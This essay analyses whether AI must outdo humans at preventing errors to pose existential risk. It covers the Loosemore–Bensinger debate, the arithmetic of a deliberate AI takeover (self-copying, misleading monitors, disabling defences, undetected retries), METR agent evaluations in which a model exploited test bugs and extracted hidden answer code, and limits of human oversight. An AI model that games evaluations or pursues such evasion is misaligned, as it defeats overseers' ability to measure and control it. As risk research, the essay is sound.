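# Limits of human oversight and cascading failure as sources of existential risk from AI

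## The claim that only a system better than humans at preventing errors could threaten humanity

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to steer its future. Wars, famines and epidemics have killed tens of millions of people without causing either. Some researchers and the leaders of several technology companies think artificial intelligence (AI) could. Others think the idea is confused, partly because people and the machines they build make errors all the time. They doubt that an AI system no better than people at avoiding errors could threaten humanity's survival.

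The error-prevention premise holds that an AI system poses no existential risk unless it is better than humans at preventing errors, which means avoiding mistakes or detecting and correcting them before they do harm. The premise is appealing because killing or permanently subduing eight billion people looks very hard, mistakes make hard tasks likely to fail, and an error-prone system ought to fail early.

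Some definitions of existential risk are much wider. *Democratising Risk* describes one, common in the most widely read work on the subject, under which failing to reach a technologically advanced future of enormous value is also an existential catastrophe. A long stagnation could therefore qualify even if it killed nobody. The error-prevention premise fits the narrower definition better, since its appeal comes from how hard it seems to wipe people out or take the future from them.

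### The five-step argument

A comment on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, turns the premise into something close to a proof that nobody will create an existential risk by accident. The comment belongs to the discussion of an essay by Rob Bensinger, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Slightly reworded, its steps are these:

1. People intend their systems to have certain abilities, so a system's abilities are part of what people want. To build the system at all, they have to succeed in putting those intentions into practice.
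2. Detecting and preventing errors is one such ability.
3. Something no better than humans at preventing errors is no existential risk.
4. Nobody can create something that outdoes humans at preventing errors unless the capacity to detect and prevent errors increases dramatically.
5. If people became dramatically better at catching and avoiding errors, they would not create an existential risk by mistake.

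The commenter doesn't state the conclusion, but it follows from the steps. Suppose somebody mistakenly builds a system that poses an existential risk (R). By step 3, the system is better than humans at preventing errors (B). By step 4, creating it required a dramatic increase in the capacity to prevent errors (D). By step 5, people with that capacity do not mistakenly build existential risks. So R implies B, B implies D, and D implies not-R, which makes R impossible. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to make step 4 believable, because if makers must deliberately put the ability to prevent errors into the machine, it seems natural that they would have to master it themselves.

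The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. The conclusion covers only accidents. It does not apply to someone who builds a dangerous machine on purpose, because that person has not made the kind of error the argument is about.

Step 3 matters even if steps 4 and 5 are false. In that case, people might well build a system that is better than they are at preventing errors by accident. But step 3 would still imply that no system below that level threatens humanity's survival, however many errors it makes and however much people let it run.

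### Machines that fail without stopping

The commenter paired the five steps with a comparison between narrow AI, which does one kind of job, and general AI, which can do most kinds of intellectual work. Both can in principle behave as people intend. A narrow system stops doing so when something in it breaks, for instance when it mismanages its memory. It then crashes, freezes or halts, and the fault impairs the system's own operation. A self-driving car that can no longer drive usually goes into a safe mode and stops. A narrow system also stays within any limits its makers set on its resources or running time.

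As the commenter understood worried people to imagine it, general AI always fails unless somebody has proved mathematically that it has a perfect encoding of human values or a safe way to obtain one. In this picture, a failure affects only the AI's purpose. Its abilities remain superhuman, and it uses them to deceive and overpower people. It also gets around any limit on its resources or running time.

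The second portrait reads as a caricature, presumably a deliberate one, used to make an argument. Engineers understand failure as a loss of function, so the idea that one class of machine would fail only in its aim needs an explanation.

Part of the answer is that narrow systems already fail this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. That input gave the answer away in testing, but in hospitals it was not yet available when a prediction would have been useful. The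 software ran without crashing, yet it was useless for predicting sepsis.

The example of the car does not support the claim either. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, a sceptic about existential risk from AI, describes a self-driving car that crashed in a situation nobody had anticipated and a diagnosis program that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease outside its competence. He proposes giving such systems a model of their own limits so that they can warn users when a task falls outside them. This would be unnecessary if systems stopped on their own when a task exceeded their abilities.

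The portrait of general AI is also dated, and later evidence partly supports the commenter. General-purpose language models usually do what their users intend, although nobody has proved anything about their values, so a general system without such a proof does not always fail at its purpose. These models also combine expert work with blunders that a child would avoid, whereas the portrait describes a system that is perfect except for one flaw. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect this unevenness, and that such blunders do not on their own show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, excellent performance on one kind of task is no evidence of broad capacity.

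The remaining difference is one of degree. Any system that people train for a purpose can miss that purpose while most of its capabilities still work, and a more capable system can do more toward the wrong result when this happens.

### Whether makers need a skill before their product can have it

Step 1 rests on the assumption that a product has only the abilities its makers planned to give it. That is true of some software, but not of trained systems. Their engineers choose the data, the architecture and a rule for scoring results, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the scores improve. The resulting system has whatever abilities raised the score, some of which the engineers hoped for and some of which they discover later. Step 1 is still partly right, because a machine has to work before it can be dangerous in the way the commenter has in mind, and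 if it works, its makers must have succeeded at something. But they may have succeeded at much less than step 1 requires.

Step 2 treats error prevention as a single ability, but an error is a departure from some standard, and different standards define different errors. A chess program that never blunders prevents only chess errors. A system could be very good at preventing errors as defined by its objective but poor at preventing what its makers would consider errors. Under that objective, a person's attempt to switch it off may count as an error.

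Step 4 is false for the abilities that people have tested most thoroughly. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, which nobody on its team could have done. Computers also overtook people at Go, and their progress was faster. In 1997, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old after the computer was given an eleven-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that had learned the game through training, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Being good at either game is mostly a matter of avoiding blunders, so these machines surpass their makers at preventing a particular type of error.

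The makers did need a way to tell success from failure. A computer can work out who won a finished game of Go, so they could reward good play without being able to play that well themselves.

A defender of step 4 can still argue that the open world, unlike games, is hard to score. Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, made a similar observation about the AI of his day, which he described as confined to problems with immediate and precise measures of success. (General-purpose models no longer fit that description.) Perhaps makers must at least be able to recognise an error before they can train a machine to avoid it, and perhaps recognising the errors that matter would take the dramatic improvement of step 4.

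But makers can pool imperfect judgements. Suppose each of five reviewers is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 94 percent of the time, so a system that learns to match it makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as any one reviewer. If all five share a blind spot, however, the majority has it too, and so does the system trained to match the majority. Pooling therefore gets around step 4 for independent mistakes but does little about shared ones.

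Step 4 is also ambiguous about time, because it refers to an increase in "the capacity to detect and prevent errors" without specifying whose capacity or when. If that capacity includes the powerful new system itself, step 4 is trivially true, since anyone who builds a system that is superhuman at preventing errors gains the capacity by building it. But step 5 requires people to have the capacity earlier, while they are still deciding what to build. Bensinger's essay similarly points out that nobody can ask a superintelligent machine for advice on how to write the program it will grow from.

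### Errors in doing a task and errors in choosing it

Step 5 is the claim that engineers who have become dramatically better at preventing errors would not create an existential risk by mistake. Even if we grant step 4, whether this is true depends largely on which mistakes they have learned to prevent.

Engineers can fail to build what a specification describes, or they can build exactly that and find that the specification was wrong. Testing, code review and formal proof work well against the first kind of error because engineers can check the product against the specification. They are much weaker against the second because the specification itself has to be checked against what people really want, which nobody has written down. Epic's sepsis tool had the second kind of error, since the software did what it was trained to do but the training measured the wrong thing. When such an error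 leaves a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, researchers call it misalignment.

Progress against one type of error need not bring progress against the other. Bensinger's explanation is that it is easy to build a feedback loop that rewards a machine for becoming smarter, since bad plans visibly fail, but hard to build one that rewards it for ever better answers to ethical dilemmas. Programming well and working out what people value are separate skills, and most people who program well would be poor custodians of unlimited power.

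Step 5 is too strong even for errors of execution. A system that is dramatically better than humans at preventing errors still lets some through. If an industry makes each operation a hundred times safer but performs a thousand times as many operations, it has ten times as many accidents. Philosophers who write about AI safety have compared this to giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall eventually. The chalk improves the climber's grip, so the climber gets higher before falling.

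Pinker defends something close to steps 4 and 5 when he calls the disaster scenarios "self-refuting". He writes that they require humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet imbecilic enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) makes the point about humans more simply, arguing that nobody would switch on a machine built only to make paperclips, with no regard for people, because it might wreak havoc.

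The first half is about how organisations behave, and their record is worse than Pinker suggests. Epic did test its tool before hospitals used it, but the test had the same flaw as the training. A test shows how a system behaves under test conditions, and people deploy systems to handle conditions that differ from those.

The second half is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own view of intelligence. Earlier in the same essay, he says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He fairly uses this point against the idea that clever machines must crave power. But if goals are separate from intelligence, a brilliant system could have a badly chosen goal and do harm without any elementary misunderstanding. Pinker answers that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but this helps only if the system's goals include the ones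 people care about.

### Loosemore's objection and Bensinger's reply

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) presents a more careful version of the argument that an AI cannot be both brilliant and stupid. It criticizes stories in which an unstoppable AI, ordered to make people happy, puts everyone on a drug drip or rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting in jars. Bill Hibbard had earlier objected to a similar story, in which an AI learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with microscopic ones. The AI in that story would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny drawing from a face.

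Loosemore traces the problem to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In the stories, the AI concludes that it should use the drip, its programmers object that its reasoning must have gone wrong, and it goes ahead anyway. Yet any capable system would know that it is fallible, because its abstract concepts match the world only loosely, new information can overturn old conclusions, and lack of time forces it to cut its searches short. Loosemore argues that a system that knows this and still treats its conclusion as beyond question is incoherent. He expects such a system to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

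Loosemore's objection is that the threat scenario assumes an inconsistent machine. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to understand countless subtleties, including how people might try to unplug it. He sees no reason to expect it to manage all of that yet fail the first and easiest test, understanding the instruction "be friendly". In later forum discussion he added that a planning system prone to such lapses would have suffered them throughout its development, and so would never have learned enough about the world to outsmart anybody. This objection is often confused with the cruder claim that an AI too dumb to understand the instruction is too dumb to be dangerous, which Loosemore has expressly said he did not argue.

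That last point is the closest Loosemore comes to the error-prevention premise. It is a good argument against the threat from a machine prone to errors in general, but a much weaker one if the machine reasons soundly toward the wrong goal.

Bensinger's essay is about that machine. He agrees that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would probably be smart enough to work out what its makers meant. But he argues that understanding an intention does not imply caring about it, where "caring" can simply mean that the intention affects which actions the system selects. The AI in the story can be as humble about its inferences as Loosemore likes. It can listen to the protests, revise its beliefs, and correctly conclude that its programmers now regard its goal as a blunder. It will still act the same way, because its goal was never to do what the programmers would approve of. If the goal is to bring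 human brain chemistry close to a certain pattern, a lecture on true happiness gives the AI accurate information about people but does not change that goal.

Loosemore answered that this changes the story. The people who tell it describe an AI sincerely trying to make humans happy, and he argued that checking with humans is surely part of that aim. If the check is part of the goal, the system has as much reason to carry it out as to do anything else, and no reason to evade it. His critics accepted this conditional but rejected its premise, because they think the hard part is getting the intended goal, including the check, into the machine. A system that has a different goal acts coherently when it pursues that goal. One critic imagined a robot told to fetch a banana that a few people are guarding. The robot talks to the guards if it has no special equipment, but shoots them if it has a plasma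 cannon. It looks insane only in the second case, although its goal is the same in both.

So the two sides disagree less about what a clever machine could understand than about which goal it ends up with. Later readers fairly objected that Bensinger's reply assumes programmers write the goal by hand, as a formula, which the machine then maximises to the letter. Language models instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and further training then rewards them for being helpful, so their understanding of people's intentions shapes what they do. For such systems, the critics say, Bensinger has shown only that an AI *might* not care what people meant, although his title asserts that it doesn't.

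The complaint is right about the strength of the conclusion. Loosemore was also partly right about design, since he expected capable systems to resemble neural networks, with many soft constraints instead of one explicit goal, and they do. But the design has not been enough to produce good behaviour. Developers train systems at length to behave well and judge the result by conduct, which reveals a system's aims only in the situations they thought to try. Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring therefore still describes a possible failure, though not a certain one.

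### What "better than humans" could mean

Steps 4 and 5 do not hold up, and the "dumb superintelligence" dispute ends with a possibility that neither side has excluded. Step 3 therefore has to be judged on its own, and it does not specify which humans the system would have to be better than.

"Better than humans" could mean better than one person. On this reading, humans come close to refuting the premise themselves, because people in charge of nuclear weapons have only human ability to prevent errors, yet they are on most lists of existential risks. *Error and Terror* extends the worry to a future in which many individuals have access to very destructive technology. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million people and a one-in-a-million chance each, that is about 63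 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and it is a large assumption that any one person could do so much damage, but the calculation shows that human-level fallibility is no protection once powerful technology is widespread. AI systems can run in many copies at once, and the copies' errors may not be independent.

A second reading compares the system with human institutions. Hospitals, airlines and research laboratories use second opinions, inspections and backups to catch mistakes that their individual members miss. An AI could be more careful than any employee but less careful than the organisation around it, in which case the organisation would catch the AI's worst errors. This is a much better version of the premise, and it fits Pinker's general view that norms and institutions keep technology in check. It also depends on human oversight, meaning that people monitor the system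 and have the authority and practical ability to correct or stop it. If those people are removed or have too little time, the institution no longer protects anyone from the system's errors.

Governments have considered removing people from the decision altogether. Bundy recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American proposal of 1983 to destroy Soviet missiles from space within seconds of launch, too quickly for any human to take part in the decision. He was among many computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the war the system was meant to prevent. The project was later scaled back to something more sensible. This can be seen as a case of institutions catching a terrible idea, but they did so after a long public argument and before anyone had built the system.

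On the third reading, a system must be good enough at preventing errors to defeat people who are trying to stop it. Blair Fix (2023), in *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity*, similarly writes about competence where others talk of intelligence. The premise is most convincing on this reading, because opponents look for mistakes and exploit them, and a deliberate takeover might need a long run of actions with very few errors. But the threshold then depends on the opposition, not on whether the system is better than humans. A fairly clumsy system might defeat divided or inattentive defenders, while even a system far more reliable than any human might fail against alert ones.

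The five-step argument must use one of these meanings throughout. Step 3 is most plausible when it concerns defeating opposition, while any plausibility step 4 has comes from a vaguer idea of general carefulness. If the argument switches between them, it proves nothing, even if each step sounds reasonable on its own.

All three readings also assume that harm on this scale takes competence, which is natural if one pictures a machine with a plan. Bundy instead thinks the danger from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that they threaten individual people but not humanity as a whole. His exception is a dumb machine with the autonomy to launch weapons of mass destruction, and he cites the stock market "flash crash" of 2010 as a sign of how exposed society is to fast automatic agents. Neither case requires a very capable machine. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can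 still cause harm* likewise accepts that systems well short of superintelligence will do damage, but expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, are less sure that the damage would stay limited. They argue that indirect paths, in which disasters interact and weaknesses within human systems make matters worse, can be just as deadly as a single direct blow and are potentially more likely. If they are right, an error could begin small, escape notice and spread through connected systems without any competent adversary. The error-prevention premise assumes an answer to whether such harm could ever become existential, but only evidence about real errors, and about the people and organisations meant to stop them, can settle that question.

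## How few mistakes an AI would have to make to overpower people deliberately

The error-prevention premise is strongest when the danger is a system that seizes power on purpose while people resist. Such a system would have to do many things in order, which might include copying itself to computers its owners don't control, getting money, misleading the people watching it and disabling whatever could stop it. One bad mistake could expose or ruin the plan.

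### The arithmetic of a long plan

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, a failure at any step ruins it, and the system completes each step independently with probability *s*. The plan then succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. A system that gets 99.9 percent of its steps right completes a 1,000-step plan about 37 percent of the time. A system that gets 99 percent right makes ten times as many mistakes and succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts, which is more than 8,000 times less often.

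This calculation treats every mistake as final. A system that catches and repairs some of its mistakes fails only when it leaves one unrepaired. If it makes errors on 1 percent of steps and repairs 95 percent of those errors, unrepaired errors occur on 0.05 percent of steps, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises to about 61 percent.

| Steps with an error | Errors repaired | Expected ruinous errors in 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing |
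|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | none | 1 | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 61% |

The system in the last row makes a mistake on one step in ten, yet it does better than the system in the second row, which makes one on one step in a thousand. A system carrying out a long plan can therefore make mistakes often, but it must rarely leave a serious one uncorrected.

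However, a system can repair an error only if it notices the error and can reverse the step. It cannot take back a message sent to the wrong person, for example. Steps also differ in difficulty. If one essential step has a 1 percent chance of success, the whole plan has at most a 1 percent chance, however reliable the other 999 steps are.

### How long a task AI agents can finish

Nobody has measured *s* for a takeover. The nearest evidence concerns AI agents, which use tools to carry out a sequence of actions instead of only answering questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent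 time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80 percent of the time. Both horizons are based on how long the tasks take a person, and agents are often several times faster.

Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025, the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. A year later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent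 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures are much less precise than they look. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR's earlier suite had few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The estimates can also depend heavily on how METR counts cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

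Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

For takeovers, the larger problem is that most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria a program can check, while an agent trying to overpower people would have to judge what they know, whom they trust and how they will react. The evidence on tasks that need judgement favours the premise. METR's November report included such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse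 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Agents can evidently complete only much shorter tasks when the work is messy, and seizing power against resistance would be very messy.

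### Whether an agent has a half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied a version of the *s*ⁿ calculation to METR's measurements. His model measures a task's length by how many minutes a person would need for it, and assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard rate. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is its half-life.

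Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 80 percent horizon, the length of task an agent completes 80 percent of the time, is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. The 90 percent horizon is about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. If the model is right, it suggests that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

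The data in METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already fit a constant hazard rate slightly poorly. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, while a constant rate would make them about three times shorter. The paper also compared failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes far better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat them.

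In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded by a fit to METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall. If *T* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −(*t*/*T*)ᵏ. A shape *k* of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower value means failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If an agent and a person had the same 50 percent horizon, the person would therefore be better at very long tasks and worse at very short ones.

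Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon attempts a plan that would take a person 2,000 hours, about a year of work. With a constant hazard, its chance of success is about one in a quadrillion. With *k* at 0.6 the chance is about one in 1,400, and with the human value of 0.37 it is about one in 20. All three curves agree at 40 hours, and there are no data near 2,000 hours. The premise looks very strong on the first curve and rather weak on the third. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 50 percent horizon would reach 2,000 hours in less than two years.

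The hazard may not even fall. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half a 5 percent chance. In the first hour, 27.5 percent of attempts fail. By the sixth hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so fewer than 7 percent of them fail, although each task's chance of failure per hour has not changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that researchers cannot distinguish this sorting effect from a real decline using curves like METR's. However well they measure such a curve, it remains compatible with a hazard that rises within each task.

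Zhao also ran four experiments on a synthetic task where a program could check each step. Two open reasoning models had to carry out either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when those steps belonged to the longer version. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. For an agent with a long plan, this means that *s* itself falls as *n* grows, so the simple calculation overestimates the agent's chance of success. The experiments are weak evidence about large commercial agents with notes and tools, but they are a reason not to estimate reliability on long tasks by measuring it on short ones and multiplying.

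The comparison between people and AI is equally uncertain. In METR's early data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failing per minute were constant, they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the data combine results from people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected anything.

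### Consistent failures and incoherent ones

A takeover requires consistency as well as reliability, because its many steps must all serve the same end. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal is a very different threat from one that fails at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure capable models produce.

They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into bias, which comes from repeating the same wrong answer, and variance, which comes from scattered answers. Error-incoherence, their term for the share of total error due to variance, runs from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where none is. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed real software bugs, and responded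 to questions about risky behaviour by AI. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to one question about being disconnected.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were still considerably more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

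Another experiment bears more directly on whether a machine could stick to a goal. Researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This makes it less plausible that an AI would carry out a long hostile plan without wavering. The result fits Grace's earlier argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that a system can push toward an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. For example, an AI that works to make Walmart profitable might forecast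 sales and plan strategy for years without ever considering taking over the world to do it.

But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a model's error falls from 20 units, half of it variance, to 5 units, of which 4 are variance. Its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though its variance falls from 10 units to 4. With less random error, the model is better at carrying out any plan, including a bad one.

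The tasks also had well-defined targets, and the researchers saw no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect it to eventually cause most of the error as models improve. The experiments therefore leave largely untested the most worrying possibility, which is an AI that steadily pursues the wrong aim.

### What an automatic checker changes

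Random errors are much easier to remove than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. An agent acting in the world often can't average its actions this way, because it can't reset the world and act again.

In mathematics, an AI system that often makes mistakes can still produce reliable proofs, because the mistakes do no harm and can be corrected. In 2026 AI systems proved major open problems, and some of the proofs are in a formal language that lets a program check every inference. A system that gets 30 percent of its steps wrong has essentially no chance of writing 1,000 correct ones in a row. But if a checker rejects each wrong step at once and the system tries again, it needs only about 1,430 tries to write all 1,000. The finished proof is as reliable as the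 checker.

Parts of a takeover could work this way. An agent can test an attack privately and repeatedly on its own copy of a piece of software before using it on anyone. But no program can verify in advance that a security team will believe a lie or that a government will hesitate for a week. The agent finds out only by acting, and by then a mistake may have exposed it. The gap in METR's results between checkable work and judgement would therefore matter a great deal in a real attempt, because the agent could be superb at the technical steps and still misjudge people.

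### Retries, copies and careless opponents

The *s*ⁿ calculation also assumes that the system gets only one attempt and that any serious error ends it. Often a failed attempt would go unnoticed, and the system could try something else. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure alerts the defenders with probability *d*, and they then shut the system down. If the system can otherwise keep trying, it eventually wins with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

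A system whose attempts fail 99 times in 100 has a 1 percent chance of eventually succeeding if every failure gives it away. Its chance is about 2 percent if half of its failures give it away, and about 50 percent if only one in 100 does. A clumsy system can therefore be very dangerous when its failures look like ordinary bugs or when nobody is monitoring it.

This formula overstates how much retries help the attacker because it treats the attempts as independent. Zhao notes that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 percent that independent attempts would have produced. An agent that fails a task once will often fail it every time. Retries help with bad luck, which the Hot Mess results suggest is common in long tasks, but they don't give the agent an ability it lacks.

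Copies of an AI have similar strengths and weaknesses. A thousand copies can explore a thousand approaches at once, or remove random mistakes by checking one another's work, but they keep any blind spot they share. More copies also give defenders more to notice. If each copy independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the plan in a given week, a thousand copies have a 63 percent chance of exposing it that week.

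The AI's opponents make mistakes too. Kendiukhov, in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that humanity's response to advanced AI may be "extremely incompetent" and that people concerned about the risk spend too little time on scenarios where the AI isn't very competent either. In the example with a 1 percent error rate and 95 percent of errors repaired, suppose the defenders miss half of the remaining errors, and that a missed error does the AI no other harm. The AI's chance of finishing 1,000 steps then rises from 61 to 78 percent without any improvement in its own abilities.

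So *s* depends as much on the defenders as on the AI. Alert defenders lower *s*, and they also raise *n*, because every lock, audit and separate approval adds a step the attacker must get right. Throughout history, people have beaten other people with plans full of mistakes, because their rivals made more mistakes or reacted too late. Humans also make mistakes constantly, but these have hardly endangered our position relative to chimpanzees, because chimpanzees can't exploit them.

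METR's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of attentive defence. METR uses both software and people to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check them. It caught so much cheating that it declined to present any single time horizon as reliable. It can't count the cheating it missed, and few companies that use AI agents check the agents' work so carefully.

### What remains of the premise

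The premise still holds for a deliberate takeover, but how many errors are too many depends on the people opposing the AI. A system that makes too many serious errors, or hides and repairs too few, will probably lose to people who are watching for them and can act on them. Human-level error prevention is not a natural threshold in any of these calculations.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI's unreliability still offers some protection, particularly against plans that depend on judging people correctly, but I would not want a safety case to rely heavily on it.

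 It may not last, given how fast horizons are growing.

More capable systems would still make mistakes. Some people expect a superintelligent system to avoid nearly all errors by simulating the consequences of its actions first. Others reply that practical skill comes largely from trying and failing, so any system that attempts something radically new will get some of it wrong. On this view, overpowering humanity would be at the edge of the system's abilities only briefly. After that, its dangerous mistakes would come from harder projects, such as experiments with physics that no human understands, and people would be unable to spot them.

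Those mistakes would be accidents. One failed step is enough to cause an accident, whereas a takeover requires every essential step to go right. A system that completes a 1,000-step plan 37 percent of the time makes at least one serious error in the other 63 percent of attempts, whether or not it has any hostile aim. Unreliability therefore protects people from an AI's plans but not from its mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends first on whether anyone notices it.

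## Why people supervising automatic systems miss errors

When an automatic system goes wrong, the person overseeing it has to notice the error, understand it, decide what to do, and act in time. The overseer also needs the authority to act, because a technician who must find a manager before shutting the system down may be too late. As with a long takeover plan, the chance of overall success shrinks with each step that has to go right. Someone who succeeds at each of the four steps 90 percent of the time completes all four only about 66 percent of the time.

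### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when most automation was still in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to automate them away, but succeed only with the parts of the job they know how to specify. They leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators then need more skill than before, because they take over only when something is wrong.

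Operators who only supervise an automatic system also get less practice at controlling it. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate. After a long period of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner. An operator who then takes over in an emergency can't easily tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often.

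Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks that preparation and must either act on very little information or take time to gather more. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

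Bainbridge calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check them. The person can't follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

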